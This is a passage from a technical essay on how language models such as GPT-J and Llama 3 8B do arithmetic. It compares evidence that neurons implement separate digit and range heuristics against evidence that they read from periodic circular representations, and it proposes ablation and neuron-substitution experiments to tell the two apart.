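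A lookup table can also look periodic. A unit that is 1 for numbers ending in 0 and 0 for all others equals a constant plus cosines with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, so finding some of these periods doesn't prove that a model uses circles. But in this exact rule, the cosines with periods 10/3 and 5/2 have the same amplitude as those with periods 10 and 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark found peaks at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 in the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons, which fits smooth circles better than a list of exact digit rules.

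They measured those neurons before the nonlinearity, but Nikankin and colleagues classified them after it. The nonlinearity can turn a smooth wave into a sharp-edged rule, as in the illustration, so both groups could be describing the same neurons correctly.

Experiments on GPT-J provide some direct support for this. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, and fitted each one's input with linear and cosine terms in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Each fit uses 27 numbers to describe a neuron's input over 10,000 sums. When they replaced the true inputs with the fitted ones and set all other neurons to their averages, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the true inputs. Most of what these neurons contribute is therefore compatible with reading from circles, but about a quarter remains unexplained.

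A network with a better understood mechanism would make a useful control. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer to add modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 59. Before the nonlinearity, its MLP neurons almost perfectly match

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{59} + \alpha_k\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{59} + \beta_k\right)$$

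where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers to add. With $k = 1$, each cosine peaks once among the 59 numbers, so such a neuron could pass for a range heuristic. With $k = 7$, it peaks seven times and might fit no label at all. Running the heuristic classifier on this network would show how many separate rules it reports when the mechanism is periodic.

### The same sums in symbols, words and code

If the heuristics are part of how a model does arithmetic, they should not depend on the problem's format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, used patching to rank the neurons for each format, and selected those that ranked highly in all three.

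In Llama 3 8B, the overlap between formats was greatest with the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer kept. For addition and subtraction, a circuit of shared neurons came close to full faithfulness when drawn from the top 100 to 500. This test left attention and the earlier layers intact, so it concerns only the late MLPs. Ablating the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

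Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They infer that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. But the copied activations came from a run that had already computed the same answer. The result shows that the neurons encode answers the same way in both formats, and it would probably be the same whether they had used rules or circles to compute them.

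The set of important neurons was stable across the three formats, but the heuristics assigned to them were less so. On average, only 30.6% of shared neurons had exactly the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average Jaccard index of 0.75 between the labels from two formats. The comparison is lenient because it treats all rules about the answer's remainder as one kind, so a neuron that responded to even answers in symbols and to multiples of 7 in code would count as consistent. But it can also exaggerate differences, because a neuron near the 60% threshold can lose a label after a tiny change in its activity.

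### Applying the five criteria

The evidence for completeness supports the choice of neurons more than the heuristics assigned to them. A circuit of 200 neurons per layer is faithful, but that experiment keeps the neurons' real activations, so its result doesn't depend on how the neurons are labeled. To test the heuristics, a researcher would have to replace each activation with the value its label implies. The 75% result comes from a test of this kind for circles, but Nikankin and colleagues report no equivalent for heuristics. The helix also passed an ablation test, since removing it from GPT-J's activations harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector. But it isn't a complete account of numbers, because for multiplying by 1.5, the fitted helix raised the correct logit by 5.16, while nine principal components raised it by 6.65. None of these experiments used adversarial ablations.

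The helix has nine dimensions, the heuristic circuit has 3,200 neurons for each operator, and the digit circuits include more than half of each layer. These sparsity figures aren't comparable, because the nine dimensions store a number and the neurons do the calculation. A model that used the Clock would still need many neurons to turn two positions on a circle into a third. A small set of neurons also doesn't show that single neurons are the right units, as Korznikov and colleagues found when they compressed a sparse network into a denser one.

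Nobody has compared the lengths of the two descriptions, and the one using circles wouldn't necessarily be shorter. In the illustration, it takes 3.3 bits to specify which of ten digits a neuron responds to most, and the same number to specify one of ten angles. At 7 bits each, the 27 coefficients for one GPT-J neuron take 189 bits, whereas picking a rule from a list of 1,000 takes about 10. The rule is shorter, but it specifies only where the neuron is most active, not how active it is. A fair comparison would replace the neurons with each description in turn and count the bits each needs to reach the same accuracy.

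Both accounts have passed some robustness tests. In Pythia 6.9B, the heuristics that lasted to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristics' contribution at earlier checkpoints from step 23,000 on. The helix predicts numbers left out of the fit, and Llama's addition module also works on dates. But the important neurons for two operators overlap by only 54% on average, and GPT-J represents numbers of 100 or more differently from smaller ones. None of the studies retrained a model from a new random start to see whether the same rules or periods appear again.

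The heuristic labels correctly predicted which neurons a given prompt depends on, but they were worse at explaining errors. Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that the model fails when too few heuristic neurons match a prompt. But prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, and those neurons gave the correct answer only slightly less total support. In GPT-J, more than 70% of wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. The model could make these errors by reading the period-10 circle accurately and the period-100 circle roughly, or by using accurate rules for last digits and rough rules for ranges. The digit circuits made the most specific predictions, but only for patches. No study has used rules and circles to predict the same set of untried interventions.

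The two sides could both be right about what they studied, because they also rely on different models and different problems. The evidence for heuristics is strongest in Llama, and ablating heuristic neurons had smaller effects in GPT-J and Pythia. The evidence for the Clock is strongest in GPT-J and weaker in Llama. Even within GPT-J, the problems differed. Nikankin and colleagues tested bare sums of numbers up to 300, which the model got right 23% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested two-digit sums with an instruction in the prompt, and the model got 80.5% right.

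### Two separate claims

Saying that the heuristics aren't real could mean that the rules are an artefact of looking at neurons, or that the model really has a single algorithm. These claims are independent, so there are four possibilities:

| | The model has one algorithm | The model has no single algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **The rules are an artefact** | Neurons each respond to part of a few circles, which the model adds as in the Clock | Several partial methods run side by side, and neurons mix them |
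| **The rules are real units** | Each neuron is one entry in an addition table that the model uses systematically | Unrelated rules each add some support for the right answer |

Evidence that the heuristics are an artefact doesn't show that the model uses only one algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

It's also unclear what counts as one algorithm. The Clock solves a separate small problem on each circle, and no circle is enough by itself, so one could describe it as four heuristics whose outputs combine to give the answer. A workable definition is that a model uses one algorithm if one short formula, in which only $a$ and $b$ change, accounts for its behaviour on every sum in some range, including sums not used to fit the formula. GPT-J partly meets this definition for two-digit addition, and the question is open for Llama.

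The selectivity of individual neurons is a fact about the models. Anyone who plots the neuron that responds to answers from 150 to 180 will see the same pattern, and ablating neurons like it hurts performance on the expected prompts. But nobody has established that the heuristics are separate parts of the mechanism, because neurons that read from a few shared circular representations could pass the same tests.

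### An experiment that could separate them

If the rules are an artefact, neurons with different labels should be interchangeable as long as their combined effect on the circles stays the same. If the rules are real units, each neuron's support for particular answers should matter apart from that combined effect.

A researcher could test this with two-digit sums in both GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Half of the sums would serve to label the neurons and to fit the helix for $a+b$, and everything would then stay fixed. On the other half, the researcher would take the middle-layer neurons labelled "the answer ends in 5" and split their combined output $m$ into two parts:

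$$m = Pm + (I-P)\,m$$

$P$ projects onto the helix's nine dimensions, so $Pm$ is what the neurons add to the helix and $(I-P)m$ is everything else they add. The next table shows what should happen on sums that end in 5. The accuracies are hypothetical, but the drop is the 29-point average from Nikankin and colleagues' ablations.

| What the researcher removes | If only the circles matter | If the rules are real units |
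|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| All of $m$ | 66% | 66% |
| Only the part outside the helix | about 95% | about 66% |
| Only the part inside the helix | about 66% | about 95% |

GPT-J's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so a rule's support for particular answers is unlikely to lie within these nine by chance. Removing other sets of nine dimensions, chosen at random or from the principal components of $m$, would show whether removing the helix has an unusual effect.

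Substituting neurons would be an even sharper test. On the period-10 circle, 4 is at 144 degrees, 5 is at 180 and 6 is at 216, so 0.62 of a step towards 4 plus 0.62 of a step towards 6 equals one full step towards 5. A researcher could therefore silence the "ends in 5" neurons and raise the "ends in 4" and "ends in 6" neurons in that proportion. If only the circles matter, 36 + 59 should still give 95. If the rules are real units, the model should drift towards answers with the wrong last digit, such as 94 and 96. The neurons would have to write mainly to the period-10 circle, because 4 and 6 are both on the wrong side of the period-2 circle. Goodfire reports that neurons group by period, which suggests that Llama has suitable ones. The changes should also stay within each neuron's normal range.

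These tests would show whether the rules are separate units, but not whether the model has one algorithm. To test that, the researcher could replace the activations of all the late MLP neurons with values from a periodic formula fitted on half of the sums, and measure accuracy on the rest. A second run would replace them with the average activation for each combination of rule labels. If the formula did at least as well as the rules on every kind of sum, one algorithm would be enough to explain the neurons. If it failed on some kinds where the rules succeeded, the model would have special cases that the formula misses, even if most of its neurons read from circles.
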